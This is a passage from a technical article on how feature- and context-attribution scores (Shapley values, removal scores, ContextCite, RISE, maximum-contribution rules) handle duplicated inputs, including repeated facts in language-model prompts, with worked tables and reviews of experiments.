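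*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found much smaller changes. It trained a random forest on a different income dataset, kept the model fixed, and grouped age in two ways, each with three different numbers of ranges. The rankings barely changed. With LIME, which approximates the model near one case with a simpler model, rerunning the same explanation changed the ranking more than grouping the ages did. Both LIME and the SHAP method in this experiment rely on random samples, so researchers have to measure the variation between runs before they can attribute a change in scores to the encoding.

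The two studies used different data, and a change of 20 positions in some cases does not rule out stable rankings in most. Grouping ages also discards detail instead of duplicating it, so neither result measures how much credit a column gains or loses when an analyst splits it into several.

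## What happens when a language model reads the same fact several times?

Language models often answer questions using documents that a user put in the prompt or a search system retrieved. The inputs that receive credit are passages from these documents, such as sentences, paragraphs or charts. To find v(S), an analyst keeps only the passages in S, runs the model again and measures the probability it assigns to its original answer. Two passages that state the same fact can be copies in the same way as two smoke sensors.

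The simplest approach is to delete or mask one passage at a time and record how far the log-probability of the answer falls. This is a removal score, and it needs one run of the model per passage. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the number of runs by deleting many passages at once:

1. Keep each passage with probability ½ and delete the rest.
2. Run the model and record the probability p of its original answer, converted to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
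3. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log odds from which passages were present, with a lasso penalty that sets most weights to zero.

Each passage's weight is its score. The penalty suits the task because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the prompt's 98 sentences accounted for most of the answer. The effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so a linear model fitted well. In tests on news summaries and two sets of questions, scores from 32 random deletions generally did at least as well as removal scores.

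Copies do not add up like this. With unlimited random deletions and no penalty, a passage's weight is the average log odds when it is present minus the average when it is absent. This is the passage's Banzhaf value. Suppose the answer has a probability of 99% if at least one passage states the fact and 1% if none does. The log odds are then 4.6 and −4.6, a difference of 9.2:

| Passages stating the fact | Removal score of each | Linear weight of each | Sum of the weights | Fall when all are removed |
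|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

The linear model does better than single removals because some of the random deletions remove all the copies together, but this becomes rare as copies accumulate. Five copies are all absent in only one deletion in 32, so a set of 32 deletions has a 36% chance of never removing them all. In that case, the answer stays probable after every deletion, and the data don't show that it depends on the fact. The lasso penalty also shrinks every weight by roughly the same amount, so a fact spread over several passages loses more in total.

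Small scores are therefore ambiguous. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) delete one sentence at a time and measure how much the model's probabilities for each token of its answer change. If every score is very small, they infer that the model answered from memory or that the passages were irrelevant, and they suggest reporting that no passage was used. But a fact stated twice would produce the same pattern even if the model could not have answered without the document. Deleting all the passages together would help distinguish these cases.

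In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) use Shapley values to choose which sentences to keep when shortening long prompts, because a removal score would treat a duplicated supporting sentence as worthless. They concede that removal scores can be faster and more effective on their benchmarks, where sampling noise makes the Shapley estimates less accurate.

### How often documents repeat a fact

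Yuan and colleagues examined two benchmarks and found that in 19.5% and 28% of questions, a required fact also appeared outside the annotated evidence. They counted facts separately, so looking up a profit requires one fact and calculating a ratio requires two. Each region that establishes a fact by itself counts as an instance of that fact, whether or not the benchmark marks the region as evidence.

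Claude, the language model that annotated the questions, searched each document for the relevant numbers and phrases, read the surrounding text and looked at page images where necessary. The first figure comes from 154 questions in MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of long PDFs, and has a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 26%. The second comes from 196 questions in MMDocRAG, which supplies 15 candidate passages and images per question, and has an interval of 22% to 35%. An earlier sample of 54 MMLongBench-Doc questions, which the researchers used to develop their rules, had a much higher rate of 43%. They could not fully explain the difference and relied on the later sample.

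The two people who rechecked a sample of Claude's labels agreed closely with each other. They confirmed strict copies in all 15 of the MMLongBench-Doc questions where Claude had found one, and in 13 of the 15 from MMDocRAG. But both also found copies in two of the 15 questions per benchmark that Claude had labelled copy-free. Correcting for these errors would raise the rates to 30–33% and 34–36%, although these estimates are imprecise because they rest on so few questions.

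Many copies are in a different form from the original. Of the 30 MMLongBench-Doc test questions with a copy, 16 had one that repeated image content in text or text content in an image, typically a sentence restating a value from a chart. The annotation relied on searchable text, so it probably missed some copies that appear only in pictures.

MMDocRAG, a benchmark that grades citations, gives credit only for citing the annotated passages, so a system that cites an equally good copy loses marks. When Yuan and colleagues gave credit for copies, 11.4% of the pairwise rankings among the 65 better systems reversed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th place, and a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for the benchmark rose from 20th to 4th. The original grading had favoured systems that cited every copy over those that cited one sufficient passage.

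### Masking one instance, then all of them

To measure how copies affect removal scores, Yuan and colleagues collected 56 facts with a copy on another page and 98 controls, whose key number or phrase appeared only in the annotated region. For each fact, they gave the models six pages, including the annotated page, any page with a copy and some unrelated pages. They then covered the relevant lines with grey boxes. Three models read the pages as images, and a fourth, Qwen3-4B, read the text with a placeholder for the masked lines.

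The table covers only facts for which the model answered correctly before any masking:

| Model | Facts with a copy | Still correct with the annotated instance masked | Still correct with all instances masked | Controls still correct with the annotated instance masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% of 51 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% of 54 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% of 75 |
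| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% of 44 |

For 41% to 56% of the facts with a copy, the answer held under the first mask but failed under the second. An analyst who masked only the annotated instance would wrongly conclude that those answers did not depend on the fact. Masking random lines with the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so the grey boxes alone do not explain the result.

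The effect is large, but its exact size is uncertain because each model has only 25 to 32 relevant facts. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% interval runs from 23% to 59%. The facts were also not a random sample. When Yuan and colleagues looked only at the 81 inputs from their independent test sample, the effect was 40% to 55%.

As a validity check set in advance, the researchers required that no more than 20% of controls survive masking, not counting those a model could answer without the document. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3 passed, at 14.0% and 11.6%, but InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol failed, at 20.4% and 28.4%. In 8 of InternVL3's 11 surviving controls and 14 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 19, the fact was still available elsewhere in the six pages, for example in a picture, so these were not proper controls. Without them, the rates fall to 6.5% and 9.4%, but the researchers made this exclusion after seeing the results.

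Missed instances probably make the main effect look smaller than it is. If the fact is still visible somewhere, the model can answer correctly under both masks, which narrows the gap between their results. Qwen2.5-VL still got nine answers right with all known instances masked. In most of these cases, the value remained in a logo, chart or picture, or a long title appeared again elsewhere.

These results matter for systems that use masking to decide whether to answer. EVICT, for example, masks the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if masking does not change it. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the annotated region, a test like this would withhold 86% of its correct answers about facts that the document repeats, compared with 16% for controls.

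Masking all instances requires a list of them. Yuan and colleagues tried to produce one automatically by having Qwen2.5-VL state the fact in the annotated region and then check whether other regions also establish it. Masking every region it accepted reduced survival to 32–38% for the three smaller models. With the annotated list, masking whole blocks of text reduced survival to 20–24%. A simpler rule, masking every block that contained the key number or phrase, reduced survival to 8–21%. But it covered three times the area, and only 27% of the additional blocks were copies, because a number such as 41% can mean different things in the same document.

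Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite with Qwen3-4B on the same pages, using 128 random deletions of text blocks:

| Measure | Facts with a copy (24) | Controls (44) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the annotated block | 10.1 | 32.8 |
| Average total for all instances | 30.6 | – |
| Average best rank of the annotated block | 13.0 | 2.7 |

The annotated block gets about a third of a control's score, but all instances together get about 93% of it. This is close to what the Banzhaf calculation predicts, since two instances would each get half of the full score and three would each get a quarter. The fall in rank is less certain, because its 95% interval runs from 3.0 to 29.4 and the scores of individual blocks correlated only moderately (0.46) between runs with 64 and 128 deletions. Anyone who reads only the few highest-ranked passages could still miss a fact that the answer depends on.

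### Which instance did the model read?

Masking one region tests whether the answer requires that region, and masking every instance of a fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact. But Yuan and colleagues point out that masking cannot show which instance the model read.

Suppose passages A and B state the same fact. One model uses A, and uses B only if A is missing. A second does the reverse, and a third combines the two. All three answer correctly if at least one passage is present and fail if neither is. They have the same value function, so any score calculated from it must be the same for all three. A score that gives each passage 50% of the credit therefore does not show that the model used both.

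Of Qwen3-4B's 25 correct answers about facts with a copy, 19 stayed correct when the researchers masked only the annotated instance, and 19 stayed correct when they masked only the copies. Five stayed correct when they masked both. These results are compatible with a model that relies more on the first instance, more on the last, or equally on both.

An analyst could change the value in A so that the copies disagree, then check whether the model repeats the new value or the old one. This would show which passage the model follows in a conflict, but it might not show which one it used when they agreed, since a contradiction can change how a model treats both passages.

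### The model's memory as a hidden copy

A language model may also have learned the fact during training. That memory acts as another copy, which editing the prompt can't mask. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.95 without any passages and 0.99 with them. That leaves only 0.04 of credit to divide among the passages, even if the model copied the answer from one of them.

Memory played only a small part in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Without the document, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 8.9% of the 154 questions correctly and the other models less than 1%. Memory may matter more for questions about well-known people and events.

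Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to attribute an answer to no passage if the model produced it from memory. But a model can know a fact and still take it from the prompt. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether attribution scores can tell these cases apart. They chose a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false value, and asked the question again. They classified the original claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original value.

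When models answered factual questions with five retrieved passages each, 1.2% to 15.7% of their classifiable claims came from memory. The rate was lowest for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and highest for Llama-3.1-8B. Among the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, a rate similar to that for claims from the passages.

Abbas and colleagues then used AUROC to measure how well different scores separated the two kinds of claim. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random claim from memory above a random claim from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

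| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.541 to 0.667 |
| ContextCite (Qwen2.5-7B only) | 0.507 |
| Removing all the passages | 0.619 to 0.751 |
| Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed value, with and without the passages | 0.697 to 0.877 |

ContextCite did no better than guessing, although this result comes from one model and only 35 claims from memory. Abbas and colleagues explain that when the evidence is redundant, the model can produce the same value from another passage or from memory, so deleting a passage has little effect whichever source the model used.

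Removing all the passages eliminates the copies in the prompt, but it only shows whether the model knows the answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 of 425 claims, so for about half of the claims, the passages duplicated something in the model's memory. Yet the model followed the passages in 191 of those 220 cases when they gave a false value. A model was more likely to rely on memory when it knew the answer, but even then it usually did not.

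Replacing a value has its own limits, because the result depends on how large the change is. When Abbas and colleagues changed dates by 2 to 5 years, they classified 4.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims as coming from memory. When they changed dates by 120 to 200 years, they classified 16.3% that way. They made these edits after the model had given its original answers, so the edits cannot have affected where those answers came from. At least part of the measured rate must therefore reflect how the model resolves a conflict between the passage and its memory, and a model that had used a passage may still reject an absurd date. In 25.7% of its records, the largest Qwen2.5 model gave the false value but also stated the true one and objected to the source.

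### Crediting only new information

A different response to repetition is to credit a passage only for what the others lack. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score of this kind called RISE. If C₁ to C_m are the passages and T is the model's output, the unscaled score of passage i is

Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ; T | all the other passages).

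Δᵢ is conditional mutual information, the number of bits that passage i adds about the output once the other passages are known. RISE divides each Δᵢ by the sum of all of them to get each passage's share of the credit.

The paper introduces the idea with a person looking for a café. A says to go straight and turn left, B repeats this, and C says to take the second right. The person turns left. Sengupta and colleagues think a good explanation should mainly credit A, because B adds nothing to A's advice.

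But A adds nothing to B's advice either. The formula doesn't depend on who spoke first, and it gives two exact copies zero credit each, as stated in a corollary in the paper. In the example, C also gets zero, because A and B already determine the turn. Nobody receives any credit, so the shares would be zero divided by zero if the formula didn't add a tiny constant to the denominator.

This happens because RISE is a removal score. Let v(S) be the information that the passages in S provide about the output. By the chain rule for mutual information, Δᵢ = v(N) − v(N \ {i}), which is the information in all the passages minus the information in all except passage i. Dividing by the sum cannot make a zero score positive.

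Sengupta and colleagues also claim that adding a redundant passage leaves the shares of the original passages unchanged. They call a new passage C′ redundant if it provides no information about the output once all the original passages are known. An exact copy meets this condition, but the claim is false for it. Suppose passage 1 gives the day of a meeting, Monday or Tuesday, and passage 2 gives the room, East or West. All four combinations are equally likely, and the model's answer states both the day and the room. Now add a copy of passage 1:

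| Passage | Bits added before copying | Share | Bits added after copying | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (day) | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 (room) | 1 | 50% | 1 | 100% |
| Copy of 1 | – | – | 0 | 0% |

The output has not changed, but passage 1 has lost all of its credit and passage 2 now has twice its original share. The chain rule gives the general result:

new Δᵢ = old Δᵢ − I(C′; T | all the original passages except i).

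The unscaled scores therefore stay the same only if the new passage would add no information even if any one of the original passages were removed. Irrelevant text meets this condition, but a passage that repeats information found in only one other passage does not.

The experiments do not show that RISE overcomes the problem. In one test, Sengupta and colleagues added duplicated and paraphrased material to prompts for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and compared three methods:

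| Method | Splitting of credit among duplicates (lower is better) | Stability of the ranking (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Removing parts of the prompt | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Sengupta and colleagues describe RISE as better at suppressing redundancy than the alternatives, but it did worse than attention weights on this measure and had the least stable ranking. They attribute this to the fact that RISE is designed to move credit away from repeated passages. A separate breakdown in the paper gives RISE splitting scores of only 0.06 to 0.10 and stability of 0.69 to 0.74, which are hard to reconcile with the averages in the table.

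In a second test, on 30 examples with overlapping passages, RISE had the same results as removing one unit at a time, to the last reported digit, as expected if both calculate removal scores. For both methods, removing the two highest-scoring units lowered the log-probability of the answer by an average of 3.79 more than removing the two lowest-scoring units, with a standard deviation of 5.48. Both did much better than attention weights, so the test supports using removal scores with overlapping passages, but it gives no reason to prefer RISE.

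A lighter version, RISE-Lite, behaves differently. In one example, removal assigned 92% of the credit to the user's question, while RISE-Lite assigned it almost none. Sengupta and colleagues consider this an improvement, because the question is necessary for any answer but does not contain the evidence. But under their definition, the question should score highly unless the rest of the prompt reveals what the user asked.

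The paper's appendix contains a more useful extension that scores a group of passages by the information the group adds to the rest of the prompt. In the meeting example, passage 1 and its copy would have a group score of 1 bit, the same as passage 1 had alone. According to the appendix, a group is guaranteed to score at least as much as each of its members only under an additional assumption, but this assumption is unnecessary. If we add the group's passages one at a time and leave passage i until last, its contribution is exactly Δᵢ, and the earlier contributions cannot be negative. The group score keeps the information that individual scores lose, as long as the analyst knows which passages to group.

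## Can a rule give every copy its full importance?

A group score can keep the credit that individual copies lose, but many readers want a score for each input. No rule can let every copy keep the score it would have had alone and still make the scores add up to the total, although both properties are desirable.

### Three conditions that conflict

Suppose we want a rule that meets three conditions:

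- Fixed total: the scores add up to v(N).
- Equal copies: exact copies get the same score.
- Unchanged scores: adding a copy changes none of the existing scores.

If scores must add up to v(N), a single input worth 1 gets a score of 1. When an exact copy is added, the original keeps its 1 because existing scores can't change, and the copy also gets 1 because identical inputs must get equal scores. The scores now add up to 2, but v(N) is still 1 because the copy adds nothing. With k identical inputs, the scores would add up to k.

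The proof doesn't depend on any particular formula, so a cleverer formula can't get around it. Any two of the conditions are compatible, however:

| Rule | Scores of two smoke sensors | Fixed total | Equal copies | Unchanged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | yes | yes | no |
| All credit to the original | 1 and 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Solo score | 1 and 1 | no | yes | yes |
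| Removal score | 0 and 0 | no | yes | no |

Averaging over retrained models also tends to split credit equally between the original and its copies, so it lowers the original's score. The Banzhaf value doesn't require scores to add up to a fixed total, but adding a copy can still change the other scores.

### Taking the largest contribution

The solo score gives every copy full credit, but it misses inputs that are useful only in combination. Catav and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each input its largest marginal contribution to any set:

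score of i = the maximum over all S of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

They derive this rule from three axioms, assuming that v never falls when an input is added:

- Marginal contribution: an input's score is at least its removal score.
- Elimination: taking other inputs off the list never raises an input's score.
- Minimalism: among all rules that satisfy the other two axioms, this one gives every input the lowest score.

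These axioms lead to the maximum marginal contribution. If the list contains only i and the inputs in some set S, the removal score of i is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), so i's score must be at least that high. Putting the other inputs back can't lower it. This holds for every S, so i's score is at least its largest marginal contribution, and minimalism rules out anything higher.

Copying an input doesn't change the maximum contribution, because any set that contains the copy has the same value as a set that contains the original instead.

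In the coin-flip example, y = f₁ AND (f₂ OR f₃), the three flips together provide 0.954 bits about y. Without f₁, the other two provide 0.204 bits, so f₁ adds 0.75. Without f₂, the other two provide 0.704, so f₂ adds 0.25, and the same is true of f₃. These are the largest contributions each flip can make, however many columns carry f₁:

| Columns carrying f₁ | Score of each of these columns | Score of f₂ and of f₃ | Sum of all scores | Each f₁ column's share of the sum |
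|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 21% |

The sum exceeds 0.954 even before anyone copies f₁. Converting the scores to percentages brings back the problem the rule was meant to solve, because each f₁ column's share falls from 60% to 21%. The rule is also unsuitable for setting payments, since a company buying identical data from ten sellers would owe each of them the full value.

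The elimination axiom requires that a score never fall when inputs are added to the list, which by itself rules out splitting credit between copies. *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* holds that information becomes less valuable when more inputs provide it, and anyone who agrees has no reason to accept the axiom.

### How well the maximum works on data

Catav and colleagues simulated an outcome Y = 3A + 2B + C and gave the models 12 noisy copies of A, four of B and one of C. Their measure ranked the copies of A first, then those of B, then C. Shapley values reversed this order. A falls to the bottom because its credit is divided among 12 copies. A accounts for 9 units of Y's variance, B for 4 and C for 1, so with exact copies the Shapley values would be 9/12 = 0.75 for each copy of A and 1 for each copy of B and for C. Solo scores did as well as the maximum in this test because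 the three effects add up.

In another simulation, the outcome was the sign of f₁ × f₂ × f₃, so every input scored zero on its own. When the researchers added two more noisy copies of f₁, the maximum was the only measure tested that didn't lower f₁'s importance. It also revealed the structure of the problem, because each copy of f₁ added most to the set {f₂, f₃}.

In the 2020 version of their paper, Catav and colleagues made three copies of the highest-ranked input in real datasets. In breast cancer data, the gene that Shapley values had ranked third then moved into first place. In each of six other datasets, the copied input lost part of its Shapley value, and in the heart disease and wine quality datasets it also lost first place. The maximum barely changed in any of them. This mainly confirms that the estimates were accurate, since the theorem already guarantees that exact copies have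 no effect.

Testing the rankings against known disease genes is more informative. The breast cancer data included 10 genes with a known link to the disease and 40 randomly chosen ones. On a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, the top three genes scored 1.00 under the maximum and 0.77 under Shapley values. For the top ten, the scores were closer, at 0.77 and 0.73. Solo scores matched the maximum in both cases, so these data give little reason to prefer the maximum, which takes more computation.

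Adding correlated inputs that are not exact copies can raise the maximum. Using records of 7,889 patients with bloodstream infections, the researchers scored red blood cell count with and without five related blood measurements. Including the five measurements raised the count's rescaled score by 32% under the maximum and lowered it by 46% under Shapley values.

### Inputs that help only in context

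In *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023) criticise the maximum for requiring too much computation, missing some interactions and crediting inputs unrelated to the outcome.

The exact calculation needs a model for every subset of the inputs. In one hour, one computer could score 19 inputs this way, or 130 if it considered only sets of up to two others. The calculation needs even fewer sets when inputs have diminishing returns, because an input then contributes most when it is added first, so its maximum contribution is its score on its own.

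A simulation tested for missed interactions using four inputs that all affected the outcome, with an extra effect that depended on x₁ and x₂ together. These two inputs were correlated, as were x₃ and x₄. The extra effect should have ranked x₁ and x₂ above the others, but scoring each input by its largest contribution to any set gave all four about the same score. The extra effect only appears when x₁ joins a set that contains x₂, but x₂ already carries some of the information that x₁ would add. x₁ therefore makes its largest contribution to a set without x₂.

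The objection about unrelated inputs is harder to judge. Suppose the price of a jar of honey depends only on the weight of the honey, and a dataset records the weights of the full jar and the empty jar. If the weights of the honey and the empty jar vary independently and by the same amount, the full weight alone predicts half of the variation in price, and the empty weight alone predicts none. Together they predict all of it, because their difference is the weight of the honey. The maximum therefore gives the empty weight a score of 1/2, although it is uncorrelated with the price.

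Janssen and colleagues would give the empty jar a score of zero. They require a positive score exactly when an input affects the outcome, is affected by it, or shares a cause with it. In a simulation with a similar structure, the maximum gave more than half of the total to two inputs that met none of these conditions. That is a mistake if a scientist wants to know what is associated with the outcome, but not if someone wants to know which measurements can improve a prediction.

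Chance can also produce positive scores, because an irrelevant input will appear to help in some sets and the maximum selects the set where it appears to help most. The researchers shuffled the 40 random genes in the breast cancer data so that they carried no information, but the maximum still gave each a positive median score. More data would help. Catav and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error, but it requires more than 40,000 rows for 50 inputs and an error of at most 0.05. The bound may be stricter than necessary, but the breast cancer data had only 571 rows.

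Janssen and colleagues propose removing everything related to input i from the other inputs before measuring what i adds to them. One way is to subtract the part of each other input that a linear regression can predict from i. This leaves nothing of an exact copy, so i gets the same credit as if it had no copies. In the coin-flip example, f₁ again scores 0.75 however often it is copied. The empty jar scores zero, because subtracting its weight from the full jar's weight leaves the weight of the honey, which already predicts the price.

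This method's scores also don't add up to a fixed total, but it needs far fewer models and handled about 4,000 inputs in an hour. With linear regression, it gave 97.5% of the shuffled genes a median score of zero. But its scores varied more between repeated runs, with a typical spread of 42% of the median score, compared with 7% for the maximum. In a hydrology dataset, the inputs were more closely related, and neither of the two techniques the researchers tried could fully separate them.

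Basu and Maji (2020), in *Multicollinearity Correction and Combined Feature Effect in Shapley Values*, make a similar adjustment when calculating Shapley values. They added a near copy of one input to a house-price dataset and examined one house. With a random forest, adding the copy changed the input's score from −211 to −108, and the correction brought it back to −214. The steps they describe would not restore the score for every model. If a linear model gives two exact copies a weight of ½ each, adjusting one copy's value leaves the other's weight at ½, so neither can recover more than half of the credit.

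### Taking the smallest contribution

*MinShap*, which aims to find redundant inputs, uses the smallest marginal contribution instead. For its chain from X₁ through X₂ and X₃ to the outcome, the smallest, average and largest contributions are:

| Input | Smallest contribution | Average (Shapley value) | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0 | 5/6 | 2 |
| X₃ | 1 | 11/6 | 3 |
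| Sum | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The smallest contributions show that an analyst who has X₃ doesn't need X₁ or X₂, but they don't show that X₂ alone could predict two thirds of what all three predict together. Adding a copy of X₃ would reduce X₃'s smallest contribution to zero too.

*MinShap* assumes that an input which adds nothing to one set of inputs adds nothing to any larger set. It derives this assumption from conditions on the causes in the data, including that the outcome doesn't influence any input. The honey jar shows that a missing cause can still break the assumption. The price influences neither weight, but the weight of the honey itself is not in the dataset. The empty jar's weight is useless alone, so its smallest contribution is 0, but removing it halves the predictive power.

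*MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) gives exact copies a score of 0, as RISE does for passages in a prompt. For each input, it selects a small neighbourhood of strongly related inputs. The score is the information the input adds to its neighbours, divided by the information that the input and its neighbours provide together, so it always lies between 0 and 1. An input scores 0 if its neighbours include an exact copy, but it can score above 0 if the selection step misses the copy.

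The ratio measures how unique an input's information is, regardless of the amount. An input that adds 0.1 bits to the 0.9 its neighbours already provide scores 0.1. An input that provides only 0.01 bits scores 1 if its neighbours provide none. Sengupta and colleagues found the clearest advantage on artificial data with inserted near copies, and mixed results on real data.

### Crediting a cause before its effects

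A method can also keep the total fixed but stop treating copies equally. Asymmetric Shapley values do this by averaging over only some of the orders in which inputs can be added. Kumar and colleagues describe a version that always adds causes before their effects. If a thermometer sends its reading to a display, the thermometer is added first and gets all the credit, while the display gets zero because it adds nothing further.

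Kumar and colleagues write that a fully redundant effect will then leave the other scores unchanged. This depends on how the rule weights the remaining orders. Take inputs A and B, worth 6 each and 8 together, and let C be a copy that B causes. Without C, A and B each score 4. Three orders place B before C:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 6 | 0 |
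| B, C, A | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 3.33 | 4.67 | 0 |

C gets no credit, but its presence still moves credit from A to B, because B now comes before A in two of the three orders. B and C together get 4.67, the same as under the ordinary Shapley value. To keep A and B at 4 each, the rule would need to give them an equal chance of coming first, for example by always placing C last.

The rule also requires knowing what causes what. The two smoke sensors agree because smoke reaches both, and neither causes the other's reading, so causal order gives no reason to favour one. The method can use incomplete causal knowledge, but Kumar and colleagues consider its sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

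### Merging copies before dividing the credit

An analyst can avoid the conflict by treating each set of copies as a single input. Verdinelli and Wasserman define Shapley values for groups this way, averaging over sets of groups instead of sets of columns. In the previous example, merging B and C gives A and the group scores of 4 each, the same as A and B had before C was added. Scoring B and C separately and then adding their scores gives the group 4.67.

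Merging works for exact copies, but there is no clear point at which two related inputs become one. A cut-off on correlation can give inconsistent groups. If X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.9, and so do X₂ and X₃, the correlation between X₁ and X₃ can be as low as 0.62. A cut-off of 0.8 would then group X₂ with each of the others, but not X₁ with X₃. The analyst must either merge X₁ and X₃ anyway or separate X₂ from at least one of them.

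Pairwise correlations can also miss redundancy, as when one column is the sum of two independent columns. Merging all three would hide that the two independent columns carry different information.

Kumar and colleagues showed with their two auditors that the list of inputs can change a conclusion. An auditor therefore has to justify the groups by the purpose of the audit, and a lender could influence the result by proposing different groups.

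### Scoring the overlap

The conflict arises because each score belongs to one input. An interaction score belongs to several inputs at once, so it can record how much they overlap. For two inputs, the interaction is

v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}).

For two smoke sensors, this is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. *Joint Shapley Values* (Harris, Pymar and Rowat, 2021) gives formulas for several such scores. Under one of them, the Shapley-Taylor index, each sensor keeps its solo score of 1 and the pair gets −1, so the scores add up to 1.

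This distinguishes the three ways of combining two inputs that all produce Shapley values of 1/2:

| How the two inputs combine | Score of each input | Score of the pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Each supplies a separate half | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Pair scores become harder to interpret as the number of copies grows. For k sensors, the same index gives each sensor 1 and each pair −2/k. Ten sensors have 45 pairs, each with a score of −0.2, so the total is 10 − 9 = 1. A reader who looks at one pair could think −0.2 means a slight overlap, although the two sensors are complete duplicates. Scoring larger groups as well would give every pair −1, but ten sensors would then need 1,023 scores for a full list.

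Harris and colleagues propose a different score, which measures the average contribution of a whole set when it joins others. For two duplicate sensors, their formula gives 1/3 to each sensor and 1/3 to the pair. It gives the same three scores when both inputs are necessary. Showing that the sensors duplicate each other requires measuring the interaction between them, which is different from the pair's contribution.

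### Scoring inputs as if they were independent

Decorrelated LOCO, the measure from Verdinelli and Wasserman that scores an input as if it were independent of the others, assumes that the outcome still depends on the inputs in the same way. An analyst can estimate it in four steps:

1. Fit a model to all the inputs.
2. Combine each row's value of the input being scored with every other row's values of the remaining inputs.
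3. For each set of remaining values, average the model's prediction over all values of the scored input.
4. Measure the average squared difference between the individual predictions and these averages, and divide it by the input's variance.

In a linear model, this gives the squared coefficient β², so a near copy doesn't lower the score.

The new combinations are a problem when inputs are closely related. Suppose two standardised inputs follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.99. If we combine their values at random, they differ by more than one standard deviation in 48% of cases. In the real data, they would differ that much less than once in a billion rows. The score therefore depends heavily on predictions for cases absent from the training data. In one simulation where a second input was close to three times the square of the first, decorrelated LOCO gave a score that was far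 too low.

Errors in the fitted model also bias decorrelated LOCO more than ordinary LOCO. Ordinary LOCO's bias is roughly proportional to the square of the model's error, so an error of 0.1 leads to a bias of around 0.01, whereas decorrelated LOCO's bias is proportional to the error itself and could be around 0.1. A correction exists in theory, but it requires an estimate of how common each combination of inputs is. That estimate is least reliable when the inputs are strongly correlated, which is when the correction is most needed.

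Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore recommend their rescaled LOCO score, which divides ordinary LOCO by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs can't predict. The score doesn't depend on unrealistic combinations of inputs, though correlation can still distort it in nonlinear models. In their simulation with 21 correlated inputs, standard random forests increasingly underestimated the score as the correlation rose. Fitting a linear regression first and training the forest on the regression's errors largely fixed this.

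### Four numbers for one redundant group

No single score per copy can serve every purpose, so an analyst can report several numbers for the group. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's credit history and three income columns that always agree, taken from a payslip, a tax return and a bank statement. Let v be the model's gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over a model with no inputs. Then v is 6 for income alone, 6 for credit history alone, and 8 for both together.

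| Number | Calculation | Result | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo score | v(one income column) | 6 | how much income can predict without credit history |
| Single-removal score | v(all) − v(all except one income column) | 8 − 8 = 0 | the lender can drop any one income column |
| Whole-group removal score | v(all) − v(credit history) | 8 − 6 = 2 | how much accuracy the lender would lose without any income data |
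| Group total | sum of the three Shapley values | 5 | how much of the 8 points the Shapley value credits to income |

Income and credit history have the same solo score, and losing either source would cost 2 points. The Shapley value of each income column is 1.67, or 21% of the total, while credit history gets 3, or 37.5%. A reader might conclude from these shares that credit history matters more than income, or from the income columns' total of 5 that it matters less. The income total is higher only because income fills three columns. Merging those columns would give each source 4, so a report should state the number of columns next to the group total.

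Comparing the solo score with the whole-group removal score shows how income relates to credit history:

| Income and credit history | Solo score | Single-removal score | Whole-group removal score | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap: 6 each, 8 together | 6 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Add up: 6 each, 12 together | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Need each other: 2 each, 8 together | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

If the sources overlap, income is worth more alone than as an addition to credit history, and either source could supply the 4 points of difference. If the sources depend on each other, income is worth more as an addition than alone. The single-removal score is zero in every row because the other income columns remain, regardless of how income relates to credit history.

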